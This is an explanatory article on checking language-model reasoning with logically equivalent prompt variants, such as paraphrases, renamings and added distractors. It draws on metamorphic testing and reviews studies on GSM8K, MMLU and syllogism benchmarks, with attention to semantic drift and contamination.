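# Testing language-model reasoning with logically equivalent prompts: paraphrase, renaming and irrelevant facts

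## What equivalent prompts are and what they test

A large language model is a program that takes a piece of text, the prompt, and writes a continuation. Researchers measure how well these models reason by giving them problems with known answers, and they can check that measurement with equivalent prompts. They rewrite a problem, called the source problem, so that the correct answer has to stay the same, and see whether the model's answer stays the same too. Each rewritten version is called a variant. It might change the wording, swap the names of people and objects, restate a rule in another logical form, or add an irrelevant fact. A rewrite changes the prompt's surface form, meaning its wording, names, order and layout, but not the problem itself.

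Quite capable models fail this check. In *When Form Changes but Logic Doesn't*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) restated the rules in a set of deduction problems, and three models changed their answers on 21.1% to 37.5% of the problems. The models (o3, Gemini-2.5-flash-lite and Qwen3-Next-80B) all date from 2025, so newer ones may well do better.

### How a reasoning benchmark works

A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with an answer key and a rule for marking. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021), a paper from OpenAI, introduced GSM8K, the standard benchmark for simple arithmetic. GSM8K has about 8,500 school word problems written by people, of which roughly 1,000 are reserved for testing. Each problem takes two to eight steps of adding, subtracting, multiplying or dividing. In a typical one, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies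 and 16 people share them equally. That makes 4 × 2 × 12 = 96 cookies, so each person gets 6.

The model normally writes out its intermediate steps, its chain of thought, before it answers. The usual marking script ignores these steps and compares the last number in the reply with the answer key. The model's score is the percentage of matches. Cobbe and colleagues noted that some solutions reach the right number by flawed reasoning, and these count as correct.

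In 2021 an 80% score on GSM8K seemed far off. By 2024 the best models scored about 95%, and some developers had stopped reporting GSM8K results. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) reviewed a sample of the problems and judged about 5% of the benchmark faulty, compared with the original estimate of under 2%. One problem has ten cattle stalls in its first sentence and twenty in its second. Some of the last few answers marked wrong on GSM8K are therefore due to faulty problems, though the same study found that others were real mistakes by the models.

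### What a single score leaves open

A model that scores 95% on a benchmark may have worked the problems out, or its training data may have included them. Contamination is the presence of test problems, or close copies, in a model's training data. It's hard to avoid when the benchmark is online and the training data is a large part of the internet.

Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, measured the effect by commissioning 1,205 new problems that matched GSM8K in style and difficulty. Some models of the time lost up to 8% on them. The models that lost more also tended to assign a higher probability to the text of GSM8K itself, as one would expect if they had partly memorised it. But the strongest models lost almost nothing, and even Phi-2, a small model with a 6% drop, solved over half of the new problems,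 so contamination had inflated some scores but didn't fully account for them.

Training data can still contain reworded copies of test problems after exact copies are filtered out. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the published training data of the model Olmo 3 for "semantic duplicates", which share the logical core of a test problem but word it differently. No single standard filter removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates they found. They then trained the model on reworded copies of half the problems in MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning about short stories. Accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points both on those problems and on the other half, whose copies the model had never seen.

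That result matters particularly for equivalent prompts, because a variant is more or less a reworded copy of a test problem. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *LGMT* that memorising a problem isn't enough to answer a set of variants consistently. This seems right for a model that has stored one wording and its answer, but less convincing for one that has trained on dozens of rewordings.

A model can also get the answer from cues in the wording. Patel, Bhattamishra and Goyal (2021), in *Are NLP Models really able to Solve Simple Math Word Problems?*, deleted the question from arithmetic problems, and the solvers available at the time still got a large fraction right. Even without a question, wording such as "3 boxes of 12 pencils" and "gives 7" suggests multiplying and then subtracting.

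Tests of deduction have the same problem. In natural language inference, a model must decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018) reported that the human writers' habits were enough to classify over half of one dataset and two thirds of another. The easiest way to write a contradiction is to negate something, so words like "nobody" often signal that label. In the data used in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025), every sentence with the phrase "nobody is" was labeled a contradiction.

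A model can answer the source problem correctly by reasoning, by recall, or by following a cue in the wording. When an equivalent prompt changes the wording, a model that reasons should still answer correctly, but one that relies on a remembered sentence or a particular word may not.

### Entailment, equivalence and the three labels

For deduction problems, logic defines exactly when the correct answer has to stay the same. Premises entail a conclusion when the conclusion is true in every situation in which the premises are all true. The premises don't have to be true in fact, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logical Consequence* points out, so a problem can be about a museum whose guides all speak Greek even if no such museum exists.

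Writing $\Gamma$ for the premises and $q$ for the statement in question, Zhou and colleagues define the three usual labels like this:

- True, if the premises entail $q$.
- False, if the premises entail not-$q$.
- Unknown, if they entail neither.

(The premises have to be consistent. Contradictory premises entail everything, $q$ and not-$q$ alike.)

*FOLIO* (Schoelkopf, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), a widely used deduction benchmark, includes a problem about wild turkeys. Its premises are that there are six kinds, the sixth being Ocellated, and that Tom is a wild turkey but not one of the first five kinds. "Tom is an Ocellated wild turkey" is therefore True, and "Tom is an Eastern wild turkey" is False. "Joey is a wild turkey" is Unknown, because the premises don't mention Joey. People wrote the benchmark's problems in both English and logical notation, and a logic program checked the labels.

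Two statements are logically equivalent when they are true in exactly the same situations. "Every guide speaks Greek" and "anyone who does not speak Greek is not a guide" are equivalent because each is false only if some guide does not speak Greek. If a tester replaces a premise with an equivalent one, the premises still describe the same situations, so the correct label stays the same.

Unlike paraphrase, renaming changes what a statement means. For example, "every nurse speaks Welsh" is not equivalent to "every guide speaks Greek". But entailment depends on the form of the statements, including words such as "every" and "not", and not on what the other words mean. A tester who replaces those other words consistently, one for one, preserves the form and therefore the label.

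### Two small problems and their variants

Problem (A) is arithmetic: "Mara buys 3 boxes of 12 pencils and gives 7 pencils to her brother. How many of these pencils does she keep?" The answer is 3 × 12 − 7 = 29.

Problem (B) is a deduction problem: "Every guide at the museum speaks Greek. Ivo does not speak Greek. Is Ivo a guide at the museum?" A guide would speak Greek, and Ivo doesn't, so the answer is no. The statement "Ivo is a guide at the museum" therefore has the label False.

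| Change | Problem (A) | Problem (B) |
|---|---|---|
| Reworded | Mara buys three boxes of pencils, each holding 12. She hands 7 of the pencils to her brother. How many of the pencils are left for her? (29) | All guides at the museum speak Greek. Greek is a language Ivo does not speak. Is Ivo one of the guides at the museum? (False) |
| Renamed | Tomas buys 3 boxes of 12 candles and gives 7 candles to his sister. How many of these candles does he keep? (29) | Every nurse at the clinic speaks Welsh. Dara does not speak Welsh. Is Dara a nurse at the clinic? (False) |
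| Logically rewritten | No rule to rewrite | Anyone who does not speak Greek is not a guide at the museum. Ivo does not speak Greek. Is Ivo a guide at the museum? (False) |
| Distractor added | Mara buys 3 boxes of 12 pencils and gives 7 pencils to her brother, who already has 4 pencils of his own. How many of these pencils does she keep? (29) | Every guide at the museum speaks Greek. Ivo does not speak Greek. Ivo speaks Italian. Is Ivo a guide at the museum? (False) |
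| New numbers | Mara buys 4 boxes of 12 pencils and gives 7 pencils to her brother. How many of these pencils does she keep? (41) | No numbers to change |
| Problem altered | Mara buys 3 boxes of 12 pencils and gives 7 pencils from each box to her brother. How many of these pencils does she keep? (15) | Everyone who speaks Greek is a guide at the museum. Ivo does not speak Greek. Is Ivo a guide at the museum? (Unknown) |

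The reworded, renamed, logically rewritten and distractor versions are equivalent variants. A distractor is an added statement that does not change the correct answer. A no-op clause is a distractor that looks relevant to the calculation, as the statement about the brother's 4 pencils does because it contains a number.

Facts added as distractors affect the two problems differently. In (B), no further premise can undo the entailment, so the label stays False as long as the addition doesn't contradict the premises. An Unknown label can change, since a new fact may settle the question. In (A), an added fact can change the answer because readers assume that the story is complete. If Mara also loses 2 pencils, the answer is 27.

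Changing the numbers in a problem keeps the method the same but changes the answer, so the new prompt isn't equivalent to the original. This is still a useful way to test whether the model has memorised "29", but a model can fail because the new sum is harder rather than because of the wording.

The altered problems are easy to mistake for rewordings. The one for (B) reverses the rule, so Ivo may or may not be a guide. A tester who reverses the rule by accident will mark the model's correct answer wrong. A deliberate reversal is a good control, because a model that answers "no" to both directions of the rule has probably not read it closely.

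Equivalent prompts can also differ in difficulty. The source version of (B) requires a small extra step (supposing Ivo were a guide), while the logically rewritten version lets the solver apply its rule directly. Some of the difference in a model's results on two equivalent prompts may come only from the number of steps needed to reach the answer.

### Testing without an answer key

Software engineers had a method for this long before language models. Most tests of a program need an oracle, which is some way of knowing the right output. *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) deals with programs that have no oracle. For example, when a program finds the shortest route from x to y in a large network, checking that no shorter route exists is very laborious. But if every link works in both directions, the shortest distance from y to x must be the same, so the tester swaps the endpoints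 and runs the program again. If the two distances differ, the tester knows that at least one is wrong without knowing the right distance.

A metamorphic relation is a rule of this kind, saying how outputs should relate when an input changes in a stated way. With $f$ for the program or model and $x_1$, $x_2$ for two inputs, it has the form

$$R_{\text{in}}(x_1, x_2) \Rightarrow R_{\text{out}}(f(x_1), f(x_2)).$$

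For equivalent prompts, the left side is "$x_1$ and $x_2$ are equivalent" and the right side is $f(x_1) = f(x_2)$, after undoing any renaming. In other relations, the output should change. For example, adding one box to problem (A) should raise the answer by 12, whatever the original answer was.

If a model changes its answer between two equivalent prompts (a flip), at least one of the answers is wrong, but if the answers agree, both may still be wrong. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 93 studies, describes a metamorphic relation as a necessary condition for correctness. It is not a sufficient one, because a model that leaves out the brother and answers 36 to every version of (A), or answers "Unknown" to everything, is perfectly consistent. Testers who start from a benchmark already have its answer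 key, and the same answers apply to the equivalent variants, so they can count correct answers as well as flips.

The method can also raise false alarms, because rewriting a prompt can unintentionally change its meaning, a problem called semantic drift. Zhou and colleagues give the example of replacing "car" with "vehicle". "My car has four wheels" supports "I own a car", but "my vehicle has four wheels" doesn't. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) catalogued 191 metamorphic relations for language tasks and used 36 of them in over half a million tests on three models. False alarms were still a major problem in those tests.

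### From software to language models

*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) brought the idea to language processing in a form that many people could use, a method and tool called CheckList. Two of its three test types come from metamorphic testing. An invariance test makes a change that shouldn't affect the output, such as a new name or a typo. A directional test makes a change that should move the output in a known direction. For example, adding "You are lame." to a tweet about an airline shouldn't make the system rate the tweet as more positive. Neither type needs labelled data. CheckList also generates tests in bulk from templates, which are sentences with slots for names and other words. In tests of five systems that judge whether a text is positive or negative, swapping one person's name for another changed the verdict in 2.4% to 15.1% of cases.

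Similar benchmarks for reasoning in large language models followed within a few years. *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced GSM-IC, which adds irrelevant facts to arithmetic problems. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned GSM8K problems into templates and added a distractor set called GSM-NoOp.

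### The order of work

Zheng and colleagues divide a metamorphic test into four phases: choose the source inputs, transform them, run the system on all of them, and check whether the outputs satisfy the relation. Natural-language reasoning problems also need a check before the run and a diagnosis after it. For problem (B), the tester generates a variant, such as the one with the rule about people who don't speak Greek, and checks that it still entails the same label and that the rule hasn't turned into its converse. The tester then runs the model on both versions, preferably several times each, since a model can give different answers to the same prompt. The results can be scored by correct answers, by agreement between versions, or by both. If the model's answer changes between versions more often than it does when the same prompt is repeated, the tester still has to find out why. The cause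 could be the new wording, a longer path to the answer, the model's memory of the original, or a script that misread the reply.

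## Rewording a problem: paraphrase and synonym substitution

The simplest equivalent variant describes the same situation in different words. A tester can swap single words for synonyms (lexical paraphrase), rearrange a sentence while keeping its words (syntactic paraphrase), or have a person or a language model rewrite the whole text (free paraphrase). All three can accidentally change the meaning. Published effects of rewording range from a loss of about ten points to a small gain, and much of that variation seems to come from how the researchers wrote their variants.

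### Replacing words

Lexical paraphrase traditionally starts from a lexicon, a dictionary that lists synonyms separately for each sense of a word. The steps are:

1. Mark the words that have to stay: numbers, units, names, technical terms, and logical words such as "every", "some", "at least" and "not".
2. Choose a few of the remaining nouns, verbs and adjectives.
3. Look each one up and find the sense that it has in this sentence.
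4. Take a synonym listed under that sense and use it wherever the old word occurs with that meaning.
5. Solve the new version and compare the answer with the old one.

In problem (A), "keep" means "retain", but it can also mean "observe", as in keeping a holiday. A program that skips the third step might replace "keep" with "observe". With the right senses, the variant is "Mara purchases 3 boxes of 12 pencils and gives 7 pencils to her brother. How many of these pencils does she retain?" The answer is still 29. "Gives" could become "hands" but not "lends", because pencils that Mara lends are still hers.

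Many researchers now let a language model pick the synonyms. Zhang and Guo (2026), in *AgentDiff*, had a model replace two or three common verbs or adjectives, but not any technical term or name that the answer depends on. Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, also had their model list every replacement, which is much easier to check than two blocks of text.

### Rearranging the sentence

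For syntactic paraphrase, Kostić and colleagues run a parser, a program that finds the subject, verb and object of a sentence. A set of rules then determines which changes are possible. For example, a sentence can change from active to passive only if it has a subject and a direct object, the subject isn't "it", and the main verb isn't "have". If several changes are possible, their program picks one at random and a language model carries it out.

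The passive version of (A) is "3 boxes of 12 pencils are bought by Mara, and 7 pencils are given by her to her brother. How many of these pencils are kept by her?" It is clumsy but equivalent to the original. A smaller change would be to write "gives her brother 7 pencils".

Changing the order of clauses needs more care, because readers assume that events happened in the order they are described. Suppose the tester writes "Mara gives 7 pencils to her brother and buys 3 boxes of 12 pencils. How many of these pencils does she keep?" The 7 pencils no longer seem to come from the boxes, so 36 becomes a reasonable answer. "Mara gives 7 pencils to her brother after buying 3 boxes of 12 pencils" avoids this by stating which event came first.

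Rewriting a sentence in the passive can also change how readers interpret words like "every". "Every guide speaks two languages" allows each guide to speak a different pair, whereas "Two languages are spoken by every guide" suggests that they all speak the same pair. The parser rules above don't exclude such sentences.

### Free paraphrase by a language model

Here the instruction does most of the work. One suitable for both (A) and (B) might read:

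> Reword this problem. Keep every number, unit and name. Keep the meaning of words such as "every", "some", "at least" and "not". Ask for exactly the same thing. Do not add, remove or explain any fact, and do not solve the problem.

A model might then reword (A) as "Mara has bought 3 boxes of pencils, with 12 in each. Her brother gets 7 of them from her. How many of the pencils does Mara still have?" The answer is still 29.

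Published instructions are often looser. Zhang and Guo protected names, numbers and units, but their description of the instruction doesn't mention quantifiers or negations. Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, asked GPT-4o mini for five paraphrases that preserve the meaning while "avoiding negations". That may suit the multiple-choice questions they reworded, but it would be a bad instruction for (B), whose label depends on its second premise, a negation.

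A paraphrase can also be too close to the source to test anything. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) kept a paraphrase only if the words it shared with the source made up less than 80% of the shorter text. The synonym version of (A) above shares 20 of 22 words, or 91%, so they would have rejected it. They then used two automatic judges to check that the remaining paraphrases had the same meaning as the source.

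### How the meaning drifts

Semantic drift often comes down to one word:

| Replacement | Source | Variant |
|---|---|---|
| "at least" by "more than" | Anyone who buys at least 36 pencils gets a discount. Mara buys 36 pencils. Does she get a discount? (True) | Anyone who buys more than 36 pencils gets a discount. Mara buys 36 pencils. Does she get a discount? (Unknown) |
| "some" by "many" | Ivo is a guide and speaks Italian. Do some guides speak Italian? (True) | Ivo is a guide and speaks Italian. Do many guides speak Italian? (Unknown) |

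The "at least" error is easy to miss because it changes the label only at the boundary. If Mara bought 40 pencils, both versions would have the same label.

Two words are interchangeable only if each implies the other in the sense being used. A broader or narrower term doesn't meet this condition, which is why "vehicle" couldn't replace "car" in the earlier example about owning a car.

Even a true synonym has to replace the original word throughout the premises and the question. If "guide" becomes "docent" only in the rule of (B), answering requires the unstated fact that a docent is a guide, so strictly speaking the premises no longer determine the answer. The new word also must not already appear in the problem. The answer to "Ana owns a vehicle. Does Ana own a car?" is Unknown, but replacing "car" with "vehicle" throughout makes it True.

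Drift gets into published benchmarks too. Kirtane, Khanna and Relan (2025), in *MathRobust-LV*, illustrate their method with a problem about two dog walkers, Denali with 16 dogs and Nate with 12. The ratio of their pay would be the same if Denali took on $4x$ more dogs, or if $x$ of Nate's dogs went to Denali:

$$\frac{16+4x}{12}=\frac{16+x}{12-x}, \quad\text{so } x=5.$$

In the rewrite, Alice has 16 first editions and Bob has 12 signed copies, and the ratio compares her first editions with his signed copies. But when Bob gives Alice $y$ signed copies, she doesn't gain any first editions. Read literally, the rewrite makes the right-hand side $16/(12-y)$ and the answer 8, but the answer key still has 5.

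This may have affected how the benchmark turned out. Before building it, Kirtane and colleagues tried four kinds of rewrite on a single example, apparently this one, with five runs per model. OpenAI's o1-mini solved the source every time, as well as the two lighter rewrites, in which both people still handle the same kind of thing. It never solved the two full rewrites, where Alice and Bob have different crops or different kinds of book. GPT-4o did almost the same. The authors took this as a sign that full rewriting is the hardest test and used it for the whole benchmark, but the models may simply have answered the question as written. (The authors did check the final set by hand.)

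### Multiple-choice questions

Kostić and colleagues found the largest reported effect of synonym substitution. They tested 23 models, most from 2024 and 2025, on three benchmarks. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge across many subjects, synonym substitution lowered accuracy by an average of 7.72 percentage points, and syntactic changes lowered it by 1.64. They conclude that models rely more on surface word patterns than on an abstract grasp of grammar.

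The MMLU figure probably overstates this. In the paper's example, the correct answer to a question about Abraham Maslow's theory of motivation is "Hierarchy of needs", which the synonym step changed to "Ladder of necessities". "Hierarchy of needs" is the name of the theory, so somebody who knows the theory well could still hesitate over the new label. The instruction told the rewriting model to preserve specialist terms, but it didn't always do so.

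Results on the other two benchmarks are consistent with this. In SQuAD, the model has to find the answer in a Wikipedia passage, and the instruction protected the answer's exact words. Scores fell 3.38 points with synonyms and 2.72 with syntactic changes, a small difference. On AMEGA, which has open questions about clinical cases, scores fell 1.25 and 0.54 points out of 50, respectively, and a few models did slightly better after a syntactic change. Altered terms might also explain why larger models lost more on MMLU but less on SQuAD and AMEGA, since a model that knows more specialist terms can lose more points when those terms are replaced.

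Some of the difference between changing words and changing structure is probably real, though. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) measured the probability that older models assigned to sentences, with no answer options involved. The scores for active and passive versions of a sentence correlated at 0.79 to 0.93, depending on the model, but the scores for versions with synonymous or closely related words correlated at only 0.27 to 0.56. However, probability isn't the same as correctness, since a rare word can lower the probability of a sentence without making a question about it harder.

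Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, got very different results from similar changes. GPT-4o wrote lexical, syntactic and free paraphrases of the questions in six multiple-choice benchmarks, including MMLU. Three annotators rated a sample for quality, and about 98% of the ratings were 4 or 5 out of 5. The table gives the change in average accuracy, in percentage points, for prompts without worked examples.

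| Change to the prompt | Claude 4.5 Opus | GPT-5, minimal reasoning | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical paraphrase | −0.08 | −4.83 | +1.04 | +0.97 |
| Syntactic paraphrase | −0.38 | −5.66 | +0.24 | +0.76 |
| Free paraphrase | +0.07 | −4.55 | +0.99 | +1.53 |
| Typos | −4.28 | −9.32 | −4.62 | −3.31 |
| Spaces around punctuation | −0.19 | −3.68 | −0.67 | −0.99 |
| Added persona | −0.96 | −4.01 | −0.94 | −0.84 |

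Averaged over the three kinds, paraphrase lowered Claude 4.5 Opus's score by 0.13 points and GPT-5's by 5.01, while the two open models improved. Typos lowered every model's score more than paraphrase did.

Both studies tested Llama 3.3 70B. It lost 9.3 points on MMLU when Kostić and colleagues substituted synonyms, but gained about one point with the lexical paraphrases in *Brittlebench*. The benchmarks only partly overlap, but a gap that wide in the same model must come largely from the rewrites and the test conditions.

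GPT-5 lost almost as much when the prompt gave it a persona to adopt or had extra spaces around the punctuation, so its loss on reworded prompts isn't really about wording either. It was running with minimal reasoning and had to reply with only a letter, so these results are weak evidence of how it handles a reworded problem when it can work through the steps.

### Arithmetic and longer problems

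Kirtane and colleagues did let models work through the steps. They tested 34 models on 130 high-school competition problems and on four rewrites of each, written by Claude and Gemini models. GPT-5 scored 97.69% on the source problems and 96.92% on the rewrites, a difference equal to one source problem. Gemini 2.5 Pro rose slightly, from 96.13% to 96.35%, and two Claude models each dropped 3.27 points. Most of the open models dropped between 1 and 6 points, and the largest drop was 11.52 points, for a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The rewrites also changed names, settings and variables, so these drops can't be attributed to paraphrase alone.

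Faghih and colleagues come closer to a test of pure rewording. On GSM8K, all 13 of their models scored lower on average across the paraphrases, by 3.3 to 6.4 points. The loss depends surprisingly little on the model. GPT-3.5 lost 3.3 points, GPT-4.1 lost 4.3 and Qwen3-32B lost 5.4, although GPT-3.5 is by far the weakest of the three. If rewording exposed poor reasoning, one would expect the stronger models to lose less, whereas faulty paraphrases would lower every model's score by roughly the same amount.

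Some of the paraphrases were probably faulty. Human annotators judged that between 92% and 98% of the pairs they saw, depending on the dataset, asked exactly the same thing, so changes in meaning could explain a good part of a 5-point drop. When Faghih and colleagues took each model's most common result across all the wordings of a problem, GPT-4.1's score returned to 93.6%, compared with 94.0% on the source wording. This would happen if most problems had at most one bad paraphrase among several good ones, but also if the model made scattered mistakes of its own, so it doesn't show which caused the drop. Faghih and colleagues report that stricter checking left their conclusions unchanged.

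Other automatic rewriting methods produce more errors. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) examined three of them in *RePro* and found wrong reference answers for 5% to 13% of the rewritten GSM8K problems and 13% to 20% of those from MATH, a harder benchmark of competition problems. One of the three methods is supposed to reword a problem without changing its calculation, but about 11% of its GSM8K rewrites had wrong reference answers.

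Zhang and Guo tested whether rewording a problem changes a model's answer more often than changing its presentation does. They compared paraphrases and synonyms with reordered sentences, new formatting and added irrelevant sentences. The main experiment covered ten models on GSM8K, MATH and HotpotQA, a benchmark whose questions draw on several documents. Each model worked in steps, and in some runs it could also take actions such as looking something up. Rewording changed the answer 19.69 percentage points more often than changing the presentation did, even after the researchers matched the two groups of variants for how much of the text had changed.

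There are good reasons to doubt the size of that gap. A 3-billion-parameter model wrote the rewordings and a 7-billion-parameter model checked them, whereas a program made the presentation changes by fixed rules. The rewordings could therefore drift from the original meaning far more easily, and matching the amount of changed text doesn't correct for that. When a second model repeated some of the judging, the gap was positive in only 20 of 36 combinations of model, benchmark and method. On a model held back for a final test, the gap was about 1 point or less.

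A flip count includes both the correct answers lost and those gained when a problem is reworded, while accuracy changes only by the difference between them. In the GSM8K results of Faghih and colleagues, Qwen3-4B's accuracy on the source wording differed by 0.1 points from the accuracy of its majority answer across wordings. Yet on 5.67% of the problems, one of these two answers was right and the other was wrong. A study that counts flips will therefore nearly always report a bigger effect than one that measures accuracy, even with the same model and variants.

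### Does a model's paraphrase make the problem easier?

Source (A) leaves the reader to infer that each box holds 12 pencils and that the 7 pencils come out of those boxes. The free paraphrase above states both facts explicitly ("with 12 in each", "7 of them"). It is equivalent to the source, but solving it requires slightly less inference.

This may be why the open models in *Brittlebench* tended to improve. Romanou and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o could be standardising the language of the questions, or that models may handle model-written text better. In *RePro*, too, some models did better on the rewritten problems, often because the new text clarified a condition or tidied up the notation. So a score that stays level under paraphrase could hide some harm from unfamiliar wording, offset by some help from clearer wording.

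If rewording simplifies a story problem enough, the model no longer has to interpret the story. *Representation Robustness under Executable Reasoning Constraints in Large Language Models* (2026) compared story problems with paraphrases, equations in words and equations in symbols, and found that five models often switched between right and wrong answers across these versions. A model that fails on (A) but solves 3 × 12 − 7 can do the arithmetic, so its trouble was with turning the story into a calculation.

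Using several paraphrasers would help separate these effects. If a model's score drops by about the same amount whichever paraphraser is used, the new wording is the likely cause. If the score drops with only one paraphraser, that suggests the cause is that paraphraser's habits or mistakes. If a model does better only on paraphrases written by models from its own family, familiarity is the better explanation. Llama 3.3 70B, which wrote the synonyms for Kostić and colleagues, showed no obvious advantage of that kind. It lost about as many points on MMLU as other models of similar accuracy.

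The choice of paraphraser seems to matter. Zhang and Guo repeated part of their experiment with different models writing the variants. Across eight combinations of model, benchmark and method, the results from two Qwen writers correlated at 0.79, but those from the smaller Qwen model and a model from another developer correlated at only 0.34. With only eight combinations, the true correlation for the second pair could be anywhere from zero to strong.

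Few studies are set up to make this comparison. *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025) always used a paraphraser from a different family than the model answering, which rules out familiarity but not tidying. *RoParQ* (2025) has paraphrases from both Gemini and Claude. But it includes only questions that a small Llama model had answered reliably in some wordings and not in others, so it can't show how common such failures are.

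Human rewrites are the best control for tidying, provided the writers don't fill gaps in the source. In *MathAdv* (2026), experts reformulated theorem-proving problems by hand, and most models solved more problems only in the original version than only in the new one. The counts were small, and the experts changed more than the wording, but a language model's paraphrasing habits can't explain the difference.

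## Renaming people, objects, variables and predicates

Unlike paraphrase, renaming replaces a problem's people, objects or predicates (terms for properties and relations, such as "speaks Greek") and keeps the wording around them. A program can do most of this by find-and-replace, so the result depends much less on a paraphraser's habits. In arithmetic, swapping one ordinary name for another now reduces strong models' accuracy little or not at all. Misleading names can reduce it more, and so can replacing every term in a long problem at once.

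### Why the label stays the same

Take the version of (B) about nurses who speak Welsh. Suppose there were a situation in which its premises were true and Dara was a nurse after all. One could describe that situation in the source's words, using "guide at the museum" for each nurse, "speaks Greek" for speaking Welsh and "Ivo" for Dara. The source's premises would then be true and Ivo would be a guide, which is impossible. The translation works in reverse too, so the two problems must have the same label. With $\rho$ for the renaming and $\models$ for "entail",

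$$\Gamma \models q \iff \rho(\Gamma) \models \rho(q).$$

Renaming only works if the tester can recover the old names from the new ones without ambiguity, so two old names must never become the same new name. As with synonyms, every occurrence of the old name has to change. The new name can't already be in the problem, unless two names are trading places, in which case both have to change at once.

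Suppose the tester adds "Lena is a guide at the museum" to (B). The label for Ivo is still False. If the tester then renames Lena to Ivo, the premises are that every guide speaks Greek, that Ivo doesn't speak Greek, and that Ivo is a guide. They contradict each other, so the problem no longer has a single correct label.

Merging two names can add entailments but never removes any, so Unknown is the label that merging most easily makes wrong. This happened in the earlier question about Ana, when "car" became "vehicle".

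Changing Mara to Tomas also requires changing "she" to "he". Some words, like "dozen" in the problem about Beth's cookies, have to stay because the problem relies on their meaning. A variable can also look like an ordinary word. Hao, Zhai and Wan (2025), in *An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning*, describe a program that renamed the parameter *a* to "coefalpha" in a partial solution but also renamed the article "a", producing the phrase "coefalpha randomly chosen point".

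Testers can check a renaming by reversing it and comparing the result with the source. This catches cases where two names were merged into one or a new name was already in the source. It doesn't catch a missed occurrence, because the old name is still there after the reversal, so testers also have to search for leftover names, nicknames and titles. *Honeyed Words, Hidden Daggers* (2026), a test of whether models notice mock politeness in dialogue, used this kind of reversal check on its renamed characters. The researchers also had two language models look for inconsistencies, and dropped 17 of 525 items that they couldn't fix or that depended on a name.

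With extended reasoning switched off, four of the five models in that study lost 3.5 to 9.7 points on the renamed scenes. The models are recent, but the loss isn't good evidence about deduction, because a character's name may help a reader judge tone.

### Choosing the new name

The label of every version below is False, but each one tests something different.

| New name | Problem (B) after renaming | What changes for the model |
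|---|---|---|
| Another ordinary name | Every nurse at the clinic speaks Welsh. Dara does not speak Welsh. Is Dara a nurse at the clinic? | It can't rely on the exact wording of the source |
| A rare name | Every guide at the museum speaks Greek. Oswin does not speak Greek. Is Oswin a guide at the museum? | It has seen the name less often |
| Nonsense words | Every plind trells. Gorvo does not trell. Is Gorvo a plind? | It has no knowledge of the subject |
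| Bare symbols | Every P is a Q. c is not a Q. Is c a P? | The problem looks like a logic exercise |
| Misleading names | Every city in Italy is by the sea. Milan is not by the sea. Is Milan a city in Italy? | What it knows conflicts with the label |

Whether a name is rare depends on the language. For *MGSM-Pro*, Xu, Uemura and colleagues (2026) had native speakers list local names to use in arithmetic problems in nine languages. For Swahili, one speaker suggested replacing "Carla" with "Zainabu".

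Replacing predicates with nonsense words matters more than replacing names. A model can answer "Every whale is a mammal. Moby is a whale. Is Moby a mammal?" without reading the rule, because it already knows that whales are mammals. Renaming Moby to Gorvo doesn't change that. If whales become plinds and mammals become trells, the model can find the answer only in the premises. If the tester has just invented the words, the model also can't have memorised the sentence, though it will have seen many others of the form "every X is a Y".

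The words have to be new but readable. *DERELAB* (2026), a benchmark in which later facts can overturn earlier conclusions, generates them with a program that learns which letters tend to follow which, then filters out real English words and unpronounceable strings. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) uses a simpler method, with common first names for people and random five-letter strings for predicates. It draws new ones for every problem so that a model can't learn to associate a string with a particular role.

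Misleading names make the test harder. In the question about Milan, "yes" is correct for the real Italy but is the wrong answer given the premises. The prompt therefore has to tell the model to treat the premises as true. Otherwise, a wrong answer may come from a sensible reading of the question.

People tend to judge an argument valid when they find its conclusion believable, and *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) lists several studies that found the same tendency in language models. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) measured it in 14 models using 160 syllogisms, short arguments with two premises and a conclusion. On average, accuracy was 10.8 points higher when logic and common sense agreed than when they conflicted. The gap was under 2 points for the best models and as high as 46.9 for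 one of the weaker ones, so this seems to be mostly a problem of weaker models.

A 2026 competition for language researchers penalised the bias directly. As *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026) describes, entrants judged 960 syllogisms, and their score was

$$\frac{\text{accuracy}}{1+\ln(1+\text{CE})},$$

where CE, the content effect, measures how far believability influenced the answers. An entrant with no content effect kept its full accuracy.

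*Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (2026) reports that misleading names in computer code made models give more wrong answers with high confidence, even though the structure of the programs hadn't changed.

### Templates, and why new numbers are different

A template lets a tester produce many renamed versions of a problem. A template for (A) could be "{name} buys {b} boxes of {n} {items} and gives {g} {items} to {his/her} brother. How many of these {items} does {he/she} keep?" The answer is $b \times n - g$. Each slot has a list of names or a range of numbers, and conditions rule out combinations that make no sense. In this template, $g$ can't be more than $b \times n$. In the cookie problem, the number of people has to divide the number of cookies, which rules out a fifth batch because each of the 16 people would get 7.5 cookies.

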